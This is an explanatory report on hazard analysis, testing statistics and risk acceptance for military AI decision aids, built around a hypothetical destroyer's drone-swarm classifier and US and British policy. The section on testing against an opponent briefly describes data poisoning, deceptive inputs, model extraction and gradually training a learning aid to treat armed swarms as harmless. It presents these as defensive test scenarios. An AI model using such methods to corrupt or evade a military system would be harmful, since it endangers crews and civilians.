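| Technology development | Choose the algorithms and the priority of new data, add encryption and access restrictions, and make the aid refresh advice that the crew has not answered in time |
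| System development and demonstration | Build in spare components, network protection and data on enemy tactics, and make the aid follow the same operating plans as its users |
| Production | Put the chosen algorithms, protections and backup power into the finished system |
| Operations and support | Install updated algorithms and keep the aids compatible with one another |

The last phase consists mainly of training, audits and data backups. For the warship, seven of the nine failure modes have at least one remedy before deployment. The other two, lost training data and outdated data on enemy weapons, have remedies only once the ship is in service. That is later than necessary for lost data, because developers could design automatic backups into the aid from the start.

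The phases are more useful than some of the remedies. The study lists "programming" against 18 failure modes, and for the warship this often means using "proper algorithms", which states the aim but no method. The warship's central failure is a confident wrong label, yet none of its listed measures makes the aid output "unknown" or adds an independent identifier.

Two of the more specific measures could create new hazards. If the aid refreshes its advice when time runs out, the officer might approve one target just as the display changes to another. A designer could prevent this by tying each approval to a numbered recommendation. The study also proposes that the missile defence aid treat the officers' own recommendation as data. This might improve its advice, but the officers could then mistake advice that reflects their own view for independent support.

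### Which remedies transfer between missions

Backup power, spare components, access controls, numbered approvals and displays that show how old the data is need little change from one mission to another.

Most of the other measures need new settings for each mission. Geographic limits work the same way everywhere, but each patrol needs its own map of protected areas. A run-time monitor can use the same code on a destroyer and a supply truck, but it needs a different threshold for each, as the simulated maintenance fleets showed. The rule for combining two identifiers and the response to "unknown" depend on how the commander weighs the two errors.

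Designers can reduce the danger of old settings by building the aid so that it cannot recommend firing until somebody has loaded and confirmed the settings for the current mission. But if the destroyer comes under attack on the night it changes patrol areas, before anyone has confirmed the new settings, the crew will need a way to fight without the aid.

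## What testing can and cannot show

The monitors, locks and displays on the destroyer are meant to reduce risk, and MIL-STD-882E requires the team to verify that they work. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests. One failed run shows that the decision aid can fail, but showing that it rarely fails takes many runs without a failure. For the rarest failures, it takes more runs than any navy could carry out.

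American testers work from three recent documents. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises on tests during development, while engineers can still change the design. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the rules for operational tests, in which future users try a system under realistic conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act physically, but not decision aids. The warship's aid therefore comes under the AI guidebook and the manual. The manual's procedures exclude generative AI until test methods mature, so they do not cover a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports.

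### From data checks to sea trials

Tests usually become more realistic and more expensive as development goes on, so testers can afford fewer runs.

| Stage | What testers do with the warship's aid | What they may discover | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Examine the recorded encounters and their labels | No swarm in the collection attacked | Whether the model learned the right cue |
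| Model tests | Run the classifier alone on recordings kept out of training | Its error rate for each drone type and kind of weather | Delays and confusing displays |
| Simulation | Put the aid through many artificial engagements | Rare combinations, such as a late kill assessment during a second attack | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Integration tests | Run the final software on the ship's computers with its real sensors | Late advice and lost messages | How a crew behaves under pressure |
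| Crew trials | Have officers use the aid in a simulator and then at sea | Wrong labels that officers accept and right ones that they reject | Rare failures, because there are few runs |

Data can be accurate but still unsuitable, as when a dataset labels every drone's make correctly but doesn't record whether the drone was armed. The manual has each programme keep four datasets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with testers so that both groups measure the model the same way. Testers withhold the fourth, the independent test set, from developers. It shares no examples with the other three and includes unfamiliar conditions. If developers could see their score on it after every change, they would tend to choose whichever version happened to score best on it.

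The choice of score also affects what a model test can show. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a chemical weapons detector trained to miss as few attacks as possible, which may then raise so many false alarms that troops cannot use it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also warns that a component's technical scores may not reflect how well it performs in operations.

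Engineers often compress a classifier to fit the smaller computer on a ship. The compressed version may give different answers from the original, so testers have to examine the version that the crew will use.

Safety features need tests of their own. If a monitor on the destroyer replaces doubtful labels, testers must check that it recognises them, acts in time and causes no new failures when combined with the classifier. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns that such monitors can complicate testing considerably, while the department's autonomy guidebook expects a validated monitor to reduce the evidence needed for certification. Both can be true of the survey boat, which has a verified backup controller, but the destroyer's decision aid has no backup as good.

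Crew trials have to include the aid's mistakes, but a good aid rarely makes them. If it mislabels one swarm in 100, a crew that takes part in 50 runs has a 61% chance of never seeing an error. Testers can plant wrong labels instead. If officers accept 8 of 40 planted errors, the estimated acceptance rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 35%. Frequent planted errors also make the aid look unreliable, so officers may check it more carefully in the trial than they would after months of correct advice.

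An officer in a crew trial can reach the right decision for a bad reason, so a good outcome may be luck. The AI guidebook therefore recommends recording what information people and software relied on and where they directed their attention. According to the guidebook, measures of how well people and machines work as a team are still incomplete.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the aid mislabels an armed swarm with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

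*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The true rate could be higher, but a clean run would then have been a fluke with less than a one in 20 chance.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 1 month |
| Below 1% | 299 | 10 months |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 years |
| Below one in a million | About 3 million | 8,200 years |

The destroyer would need an even lower rate, about one in 20 million per swarm, to reach MIL-STD-882E's Improbable level over its life. Supporting a claim of that rate would take 60 million trials without a failure.

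A good aid can also easily fail a test that requires 300 trials without an error. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing. After one error, the team would need about 473 trials in total, with no second error, to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. But the team has to choose its rule before testing starts. If it plans 299 trials and extends them to 473 whenever it sees a single error, an aid with a true failure rate of 1% passes about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

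### When the bound holds

The bound applies only to the mix of situations that the testers sampled. If 10 of the 300 clean trials took place in fog, the upper bound for fog alone is 26%. A commander who took the ship into a foggy strait because of the "below 1%" figure would be relying on only ten trials in fog.

The trials also have to be independent. If recordings from the same flight tend to succeed or fail together, 300 recordings from 30 flights amount to fewer than 300 independent trials. In the worst case they count as 30, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. Testers also need to count armed and harmless swarms separately, because 300 correct labels on harmless drones don't show how often the system misses an attack. Waiting for real encounters would take too long. On the peacetime patrol, where 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, the ship would have to track about 300,000 contacts to meet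 300 hostile ones.

Any change to the software weakens the link between past trials and future performance. If developers retrained the model every month and testers ran ten live trials a week, each version would get about 43 trials before it was replaced. Even if none of the 43 failed, they would support only the claim that the version's failure rate is below 7%.

Leveson and Thomas raise a more basic objection to using probability here, which is that software errors are not random. The Department of Defense similarly points out that software does not wear out and that the discovery of its defects does not follow the usual statistical models of failure. The bound can still hold, because the randomness can come from the situations instead of the software. A classifier with fixed parameters may fail on the same inputs every time, and *p* is then the chance that the next swarm produces one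 of those inputs. The testers still have to draw their situations at random from those the ship will meet. That condition fails if an enemy chooses the situation, however many trials the aid has passed.

### Choosing the conditions

Testers cannot try every condition in the operating envelope. Five factors, such as weather, range, drone type, number of drones and sea traffic, with four settings each, give 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing can cover every pair of settings in 16 well-chosen runs. These runs would reveal a failure that occurs whenever fog coincides with heavy traffic, but might miss one that also requires a particular drone type.

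Engineers often interpolate between test conditions. If a radar works at 10 and 20 kilometres, they assume it works at 15. This is usually safe for an aircraft, because performance changes smoothly and engineers can use physics to identify the exceptions, such as flight near the speed of sound. They have no comparable theory for learned models. According to the AI guidebook, a learned model's failures can be scattered throughout the range of conditions, so standard experimental designs tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are.

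The Department of Defense advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst case, testers can use a program that searches for failures, using each result to choose the next input. For example, if a decision aid responds slowly to four drones at low altitude, the program tries three drones, then five, then a lower altitude.

The results of such a search do not estimate the failure rate in service. If testers concentrate on hard cases and the aid fails in 30% of them, it may fail in only 1% of ordinary encounters.

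### Testing against an opponent

Operational testers have to treat the enemy as part of the environment. Under the manual, tests of survivability and lethality must include poisoned data, inputs designed to deceive the model, and attempts to extract information from it. For the destroyer, an opposing team could also fly small harmless swarms past the ship for a week and then send one carrying simulated weapons. If the aid learns at sea, this would show whether the enemy can train it to treat swarms as harmless. A fixed script would be less useful, because a real opponent would change tactics after seeing how the ship responded.

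When such a team finds a weakness, the evidence is strong because anyone can repeat the attack, but when it finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on how hard it tried. The 3/*n* bound does not apply, because the team chose its attacks instead of drawing them at random. A useful report would state how long the team worked, whether it had access to the model and which attacks it tried. If a team without access finds nothing in two days, that is weak evidence that an enemy who has captured a copy would also find nothing.

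Most searches of this kind also need a simulator, because no navy can fly thousands of swarms at a ship. The AI guidebook notes that the automated tools depend on having a simulator that is accredited for the purpose.

### Does the simulation match the sea?

A fast simulation can cover an enormous number of conditions, and the Department of Defense writes of trillions of scenarios. But three million simulated engagements without a failure support a failure rate below one in a million only in the simulated world. If the simulated radar never produces false echoes from waves, more runs will not show how the aid handles them.

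Testers check a simulation by running the same engagements in it and at sea. If they compare only successes and failures, they need many live runs to tell whether the simulation is accurate. Suppose the simulation predicts a 1% failure rate and the true rate is 5%. Thirty live runs would have a 21% chance of producing no failures, and the team might wrongly conclude that the simulation was accurate.

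Testers learn more from measurements than from pass-or-fail results. They can compare the range at which the aid first labels a swarm, the time it takes and the confidence it reports. If the average range is nine kilometres in simulation and seven at sea, a dozen trials might be enough to show the difference. The autonomy guidebook recommends comparing the spread of results as well as the average, since a simulation can get the average right but fail to reproduce the occasional very late detection.

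The Department of Defense also recommends that the government own the simulation, to keep it independent of the developer's goals, and that testers run the system's actual software in it where practical. When live results disagree with simulated ones, the team should find and fix the flaw in the simulation, then rerun the affected simulated tests. The fixed simulation then needs to be checked against new live trials, because agreement with the data used to fix it is weak evidence that it is accurate.

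### Which results carry over to another mission

Tests of a component can serve many missions if testers report the results separately for each condition. The chance of a missed swarm on a given patrol is then:

P(miss) = Σ (share of encounters in a condition × miss rate in that condition)

The navy can estimate the classifier's miss rate on a patrol by weighting its miss rate in each condition, taken from component tests, by the share of encounters in that condition. Suppose the classifier misses 0.5% of armed swarms in clear weather and 8% in fog. It would miss 1.25% on a patrol with fog in 10% of encounters, and 4.25% on a patrol with fog in half of them. The navy can calculate this without another trial, as long as the sensors, drones and tactics are the same. If the new area contains an untested drone type, the navy cannot complete the calculation because it has no miss rate for that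 type.

Other results depend on the mission. An officer's response time, for example, varies with the rules of engagement, the other contacts and what headquarters expects. Components that pass tests separately can also fail when used together, as the conflicting aids did in the airfield scenario. The Department of Defense advises testing single components first, such as a target detector and its camera, then larger assemblies and finally the whole system. It adds that even integration tests may not reveal every interaction that occurs in use.

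| Test result | Can another mission reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Processing time on the ship's computer | Yes, if the hardware, software and workload are the same |
| Miss rate in fog | Yes, for the same sensors, drones and tactics |
| Share of alarms that are right | Only after recalculation with the new base rate |
| Officer's response to a wrong label | Only if the time, orders and workload are similar |
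| Whether the ship can defend itself | No, the navy needs a new mission trial |

### What to repeat after an update

The manual requires the programme manager to set criteria that trigger new operational tests after a system enters service, but leaves their content to the programme. For the warship, they might look like this:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | All recorded tests, the search for weak points and a sample of live trials |
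| New radar | Model tests on its data, then integration tests |
| New display | Crew trials |
| New patrol area | Model tests for local conditions and crew trials under local orders |

Recorded tests are easy to repeat, so a team can automate them and run them after every update. The team should compare the old and new versions' individual answers as well as their scores. Two versions that each label 99% of contacts correctly can disagree on up to 2% of them if they make entirely different mistakes. In a collection of 100,000 contacts, that is up to 2,000 changed labels, which specialists can review before the ship receives the update. The collection should also include contacts that earlier versions got wrong, because retraining can bring back old errors.

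These comparisons cannot show how the new version handles a situation that nobody recorded, which is the main reason to repeat some live trials. The earlier live trials still have some value if the new version behaves almost identically. The autonomy guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which testers can use to combine earlier evidence with new results. They still have to decide how much weight to give the old trials, and a programme that is behind schedule has an incentive to give them too much. The level of rigour may also require particular tests regardless of the statistical results.

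### The drone boat trials of 2025

In July 2025, the US Navy ran a test off California to demonstrate its leading autonomous drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported that the boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes it as apparently the first prominent accident between two drone vessels.

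Weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, someone mistakenly sent a command that started the engine of a drone boat under tow. The drone boat accelerated, and the captain of a support boat ended up in the water. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), which summarises the Reuters report, lists software problems, communication failures and human error among the causes of the programme's difficulties.

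Testing either company's boat alone might never have put a stalled boat made by the other in its path, so the collision is a good reason to test systems together. The published accounts do not establish why the moving boat failed to avoid the obstacle. Its sensors might have missed the stalled boat, its software might have miscalculated the distance, or its instructions might not have covered the situation, and each cause would need a different remedy.

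A failure rate also cannot be calculated from the accidents, because the reports omit the number of runs the Navy completed. One collision in 20 runs would be alarming, but one in 20,000 might not be. Sources described a series of setbacks to Reuters, which suggests that the problem was not limited to one unlucky day.

Trials are supposed to expose faults before a system enters service, and a fault on an empty boat endangers nobody aboard. CNAS argues that test safety rules should account for the different risk to human life when a system has no crew, so that testing can be more efficient. The captain's accident is a reason to apply that advice carefully, because people often work close to uncrewed boats during trials.

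### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The armed services run most operational tests themselves. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, oversees the tests of major weapons and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The office also issued the manual for testing AI. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

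GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the audit agency of Congress, shows that the office has since regained some posts.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| All areas | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. That works out to about 3.0 programmes per civilian post before the cuts and 3.8 in January 2026, if the list had not changed again by then.

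Hegseth justified the staff cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). Jones's *After DOT&E* presents the reorganisation as a chance to reduce bureaucracy and concentrate on the duties that the law requires. The services still conduct the tests, so having fewer staff to oversee them would not necessarily reduce the number of tests.

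Critics reply that the overseers are useful because they are independent. A service that wants a weapon has a reason to choose easy test conditions, and an outside office can object. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that the order also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise.

In August 2026, members of the congressional armed services committees wrote to Hegseth asking him to reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They quoted GAO's finding that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they now covered more programmes or unfamiliar kinds of warfare, and had lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. The letter cites GAO for a figure of 126 civilian posts before the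 cuts, but the posts in GAO's table add up to 89.

The critics have evidence about the office's capacity, but none that links the cuts to a particular weapon failure. The lack of such evidence is only weakly reassuring, because an office with fewer people will also document fewer failures. The claimed savings are not well established either. According to the letter, as of May 2026 the Pentagon had still provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

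GAO's work partly supports the complaint that testing takes too long. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly during development. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven and partly with five. But involving testers earlier requires staff, and the testing office now has about half as many civilian posts as before.

Under the manual, the office reviews test plans and approves departures from the rules only for programmes on the oversight list. If the warship's aid is not on the list, the Navy still has to keep an independent test set and test the aid with a crew, but the office has no duty to check the plan.

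## Who accepts the remaining risk, and on what evidence

The warship's decision aid could still give a wrong label, no matter how many tests it passes. An official has to accept that risk before the crew uses the aid. Under Pentagon acquisition policy, the level of risk determines which official has to accept it.

| Remaining risk | Who may accept it in an American programme |
|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, the top procurement official of a service |
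| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager |

This arrangement gives a programme a reason to understate risks. The earlier ranking rated the hazard of an unopposed swarm as Serious if the officer checks the aid independently and High if the officer accepts most of its wrong labels. An assumption about how a tired officer uses the aid therefore determines whether the case reaches the Navy's top procurement official. Whoever signs would do well to ask about that assumption before looking at the matrix.

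In November 2025 the Pentagon began replacing program executive officers, who hold the middle post, with "portfolio acquisition executives", who have wider powers. On 1 October 2026, the Army's acting secretary ordered the creation of one for autonomy, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That official would presumably decide whether to accept serious risks in the Army's autonomous systems, while the same order calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and weapons by fiscal year 2028.

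### How the Army releases equipment

After each risk is accepted, the Army must still approve the equipment before issuing it to soldiers. In this separate decision, called materiel release, it certifies that the item is safe, suitable for its purpose and possible to maintain. If soldiers are to try the item before materiel release, the Army's test command must first issue a safety release that states the known hazards and the limits on the trial.

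A full release means the item has met its requirements. A conditional release gives units an item with known shortcomings, under restrictions and with a plan to correct the shortcomings. An urgent release serves units with a pressing operational need. A driverless supply truck that sometimes fails to detect pedestrians at night might get a conditional release for daytime use on closed roads. This restriction protects people only if the receiving unit follows it, so part of the risk passes from the engineers to a local commander.

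### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Some weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials, who must review them twice under DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (last rewritten in January 2023).

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
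| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The controls, training and doctrine make this possible in practice |
| Control | The weapon can keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator | Safeguards against unintended engagements work |
| Tests | The programme has adequate test plans | The weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts |
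| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise "appropriate" judgement by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

The directive governs weapons, so a program that only advises an officer does not need the senior review. The directive also exempts human-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks, provided the targets are objects and not people. The Navy could therefore change the warship's aid from recommending fire to opening fire unless the officer objects, and the new version might still not need the senior review, though ordinary safety, test and legal requirements would apply. An uncrewed boat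 that hunted enemy vessels by itself would need both approvals.

The exemption is practical because a crew under attack by dozens of missiles cannot approve each interception. But Patriot batteries doing this kind of defensive work shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, so the exemption cannot be justified by claiming that such weapons have been harmless.

In June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum that directs security agencies to adopt AI faster but also lists "assurance" among its four pillars, meaning that systems should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva's version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline fell in early September,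 but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive.

The definitions may need the most work. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the current definitions over replacing them. A small change of wording could decide whether three senior officials or none examine the warship's decision aid. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine makes agreed definitions more urgent. NDTV quotes its prediction that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

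### The British safety case and JSP 936

An American official can accept hazards one at a time without reading an argument that the whole system is safe. In Britain, Defence Standard 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's counterpart to MIL-STD-882E, requires defence programmes to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British practice also requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a programme must keep adding protection until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. A senior officer called a duty holder is then personally accountable for the risk to life from operating the equipment.

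The ministry added rules for AI in November 2024 with Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Each defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Teams must assess ethical as well as technical risks, refer riskier projects to more senior people, and keep evidence throughout planning, development, testing and use. They also apply five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability.

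JSP 936 covers decision aids as well as weapons, so it would apply to a British version of the warship's aid even if an officer decided whether to fire. It does not set a permitted error rate, so a British duty holder, like an American programme executive assessing the same aid, would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

### A small safety case for the warship

The simplified case below covers armed swarms that the aid wrongly labels as harmless. The trial results are invented.

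| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On open-sea patrols in the next six months, a wrong label will leave fewer than 1 in 100 armed swarms unopposed |
| Argument | A wrong label leaves a swarm unopposed only if the aid makes the error and the officer accepts it |
| Evidence about the aid | The aid made no such error in 149 independent trials with armed swarms, so its error rate is probably below 2% |
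| Evidence about the officer | Officers accepted 8 of 40 wrong labels that testers planted, so the acceptance rate is probably below 35% |
| Doubt that would defeat the claim | After months of correct advice, officers may stop checking |

Multiplying the two upper limits gives:

0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007

This is 0.7%, which supports the claim. But if officers at sea come to accept nine wrong labels out of ten, the limit becomes 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%, and the same evidence no longer supports the claim. More trials of the classifier alone would be an expensive way to fix this, because the doubt is about the officers. The team could repeat the planted errors with crews who have used the aid for months, or give the officer a camera picture that does not pass through the aid. Otherwise, the official could approve a shorter patrol, or sign with the doubt on record.

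A reviewer could raise two more objections to the case. If Navy pilots flew all 149 trial swarms in patterns that the developers knew, the 2% limit does not apply to an enemy who has studied the aid. The claim also does not cover fishing drones that the aid labels as hostile, which need a separate argument.

### Do authors of safety cases look for faults?

The main objection to safety cases is that their authors set out to show that a system is safe. They may collect evidence that supports this claim and explain away the rest without intending to deceive anyone. Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, makes this criticism and argues that analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe. The author also often works for the contractor, and finding the system unsafe would delay payment.

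The standard example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The contractor had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. When the contractor handed it over, more than 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and more than 30% were "unclassified".

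Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to change what authors look for. Other defenders build the search for faults into the method, as Bloomfield and colleagues do with defeaters and counter-cases. They can also point out that the objection applies to any approval in which the builder supplies the evidence. An engineer who wants a hazard to rank as Medium can skew the scores in a risk matrix just as easily, and a written argument at least gives an outsider something to challenge.

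The reply works only if such an outsider exists, because a contractor is likely to choose defeaters it can answer. For the warship, the reviewer should have access to the raw trial records, enough knowledge of machine learning to question them, and pay that does not depend on approval. Little experimental evidence shows whether safety cases prevent more accidents than other methods, so the main argument for them is that they make the reasoning visible.

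### Risk to the mission, the force and civilians

What counts as "safe enough" also depends on who faces the danger. The Joint Staff's manual on risk analysis divides military risk into risk to mission (the chance that a force fails at its task) and risk to force (which includes harm to its own people and equipment). Risk to civilians needs separate attention because a decision can reduce both of these risks while putting civilians in more danger.

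Suppose the destroyer escorts a convoy through a strait where it meets 10 armed swarms and 1,000 harmless groups of drones in a year. The table shows what would happen on average if the crew followed every label.

| Decision | Armed swarms unopposed | Harmless groups hit | Convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a setting that raises alarms readily (misses 1% of armed swarms, flags 2% of harmless groups) | 0.1 | 20 | Escorted |
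| Use a cautious setting (misses 5%, flags 0.2%) | 0.5 | 2 | Escorted |
| Keep the ship out of the strait | 0 | 0 | Unescorted |

Moving from the cautious setting to the less cautious one prevents 0.4 unopposed attacks a year but destroys 18 more harmless groups. An official who reads only the hazard tracking system's entry for the unopposed swarm would see an improvement. The third option looks safest in both middle columns, but it shifts danger to the convoy's crews, who may also be civilians.

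Better sensors or more time can reduce several risks at once, so not every decision trades one risk for another. When a decision does, the acquisition official should see the figures side by side and state which risk is going up. Whatever setting the official approves, a commander must still take feasible precautions to spare civilians in each engagement, because accepting the engineering risk does not make an attack lawful.

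### GAO's review of ten AI projects

There is little public evidence of how American officials handle these decisions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is the closest source, but it covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI lawful, safe and trustworthy. That programme overlaps with system safety but does not replace risk acceptance under MIL-STD-882E, so a project can satisfy one and neglect the other.

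GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the review on the little-known blog Bot Mutiny, lists five armed services, three agencies and two commands. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the source for most of the answers below, reports that respondents answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025.

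| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six offices had identified some and four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment | Seven expected it and three did not know |
| Oversight bodies in the component's guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in the component's guidance | Seven had taken steps |
| Project requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four had none |

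The last answer is not entirely clear because two news reports describe the four projects differently. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports that their requirements were not "aligned" with the tenets, which could mean a partial mismatch. EconoTimes reports that they had no matching requirements.

Identifying hazards is the second element of MIL-STD-882E, so the six offices that had identified risks are not necessarily the ones to worry about. A targeting project that has found no hazards has probably not looked hard enough. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, though, which may explain some of the "no" and "don't know" answers.

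The tenets have little force. They come from a 2021 memorandum, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memorandum is not a department instruction. A programme manager who ignores the tenets does not break a rule comparable to the requirement to accept risk before exposure.

GAO also found gaps in the Pentagon's central oversight of AI. The Pentagon's AI office had authority for ten Responsible AI posts but had filled only three by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and during that time officials in four components had problems that collaboration could have eased. Bot Mutiny also reports that the Marine Corps could not get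 Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and that the Air Force could not see enough of the data and algorithms inside companies' proprietary models. The Air Force's problem matters for any safety case, because an official cannot check a data analysis that the supplier will not show.

The review cannot show how common these problems are. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought there were more. The survey covered less than 3% of them, and GAO warns against generalising from it. The answers also came from officials involved in the projects, who had some reason to present their work favourably. The survey closed five months before the Pentagon's current AI strategy appeared, so it cannot show how that strategy affected oversight.

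GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and act on staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, but a GAO representative confirmed to NPR that it had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials in the AI office had earlier told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

### Is delay a risk?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the new AI strategy in January 2026. It calls for an "AI-first" force on a wartime footing, sets new deadlines for development and directs the department to measure how new AI affects missions. GAO notes that the strategy also redefines part of Responsible AI to mean using models free of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Hegseth explained the reasoning in a speech that month, saying that military AI was a race in which the risks "of moving too slowly outweigh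 the impacts of imperfect alignment".

A memorandum of 28 September 2026 on weapons against drones turns this reasoning into rules. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out several that would affect equipment like the warship's aid:

- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.
- Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force.
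- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
- Officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk.

Hegseth has since reissued the memorandum, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on 10 November.

Delaying the aid's deployment can kill people, and the harm can be estimated. Suppose, as before, that a crew fails to stop 10 of every 100 armed swarms without the aid and 5 with it, and that three more months of trials have a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise lead ships to destroy ten harmless craft. On average, the trials save one craft. If the fleet meets 400 armed swarms a year, crews will fail to stop five more swarms during the delay, so the trials are worthwhile only if destroying a harmless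 craft is more than five times as bad as failing to stop a swarm. If the fleet meets two swarms a year, crews will fail to stop an average of 0.025 more swarms, so the trials are worthwhile unless failing to stop a swarm is more than 40 times as bad as destroying a harmless craft.

The argument for speed is strong for a fleet under attack but weak for one at peace. People who claim that slowness is the greater risk in general skip this comparison. They also assume that the aid helps, which is one of the things the trials are meant to establish.

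Some of the counter-drone rules make sense on safety grounds. A second review of an unchanged system wastes specialists' time, and an interim approval with firm limits can help a crew now while evidence accumulates. The ban on repeat reviews is harder to apply to machine-learning software, because retraining the aid or moving it to a strait full of fishing boats may create new risks that the Navy might not discover until someone reviews the change. The rule on signed explanations may also push officials toward approval, because they have to justify a refusal to a task force that exists to field counter-drone systems, while the harm from a careless approval may not appear for years.

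Critics of the strategy mostly argue that care and speed do not conflict. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, because testing teaches operators what a system can and cannot do. In a letter of 21 September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed "growing concern" that agencies had put rapid adoption and experiments ahead of effective governance. Neither the senators nor Hegseth have published an estimate of how many mishaps a given delay would prevent, or how many losses it would cause.

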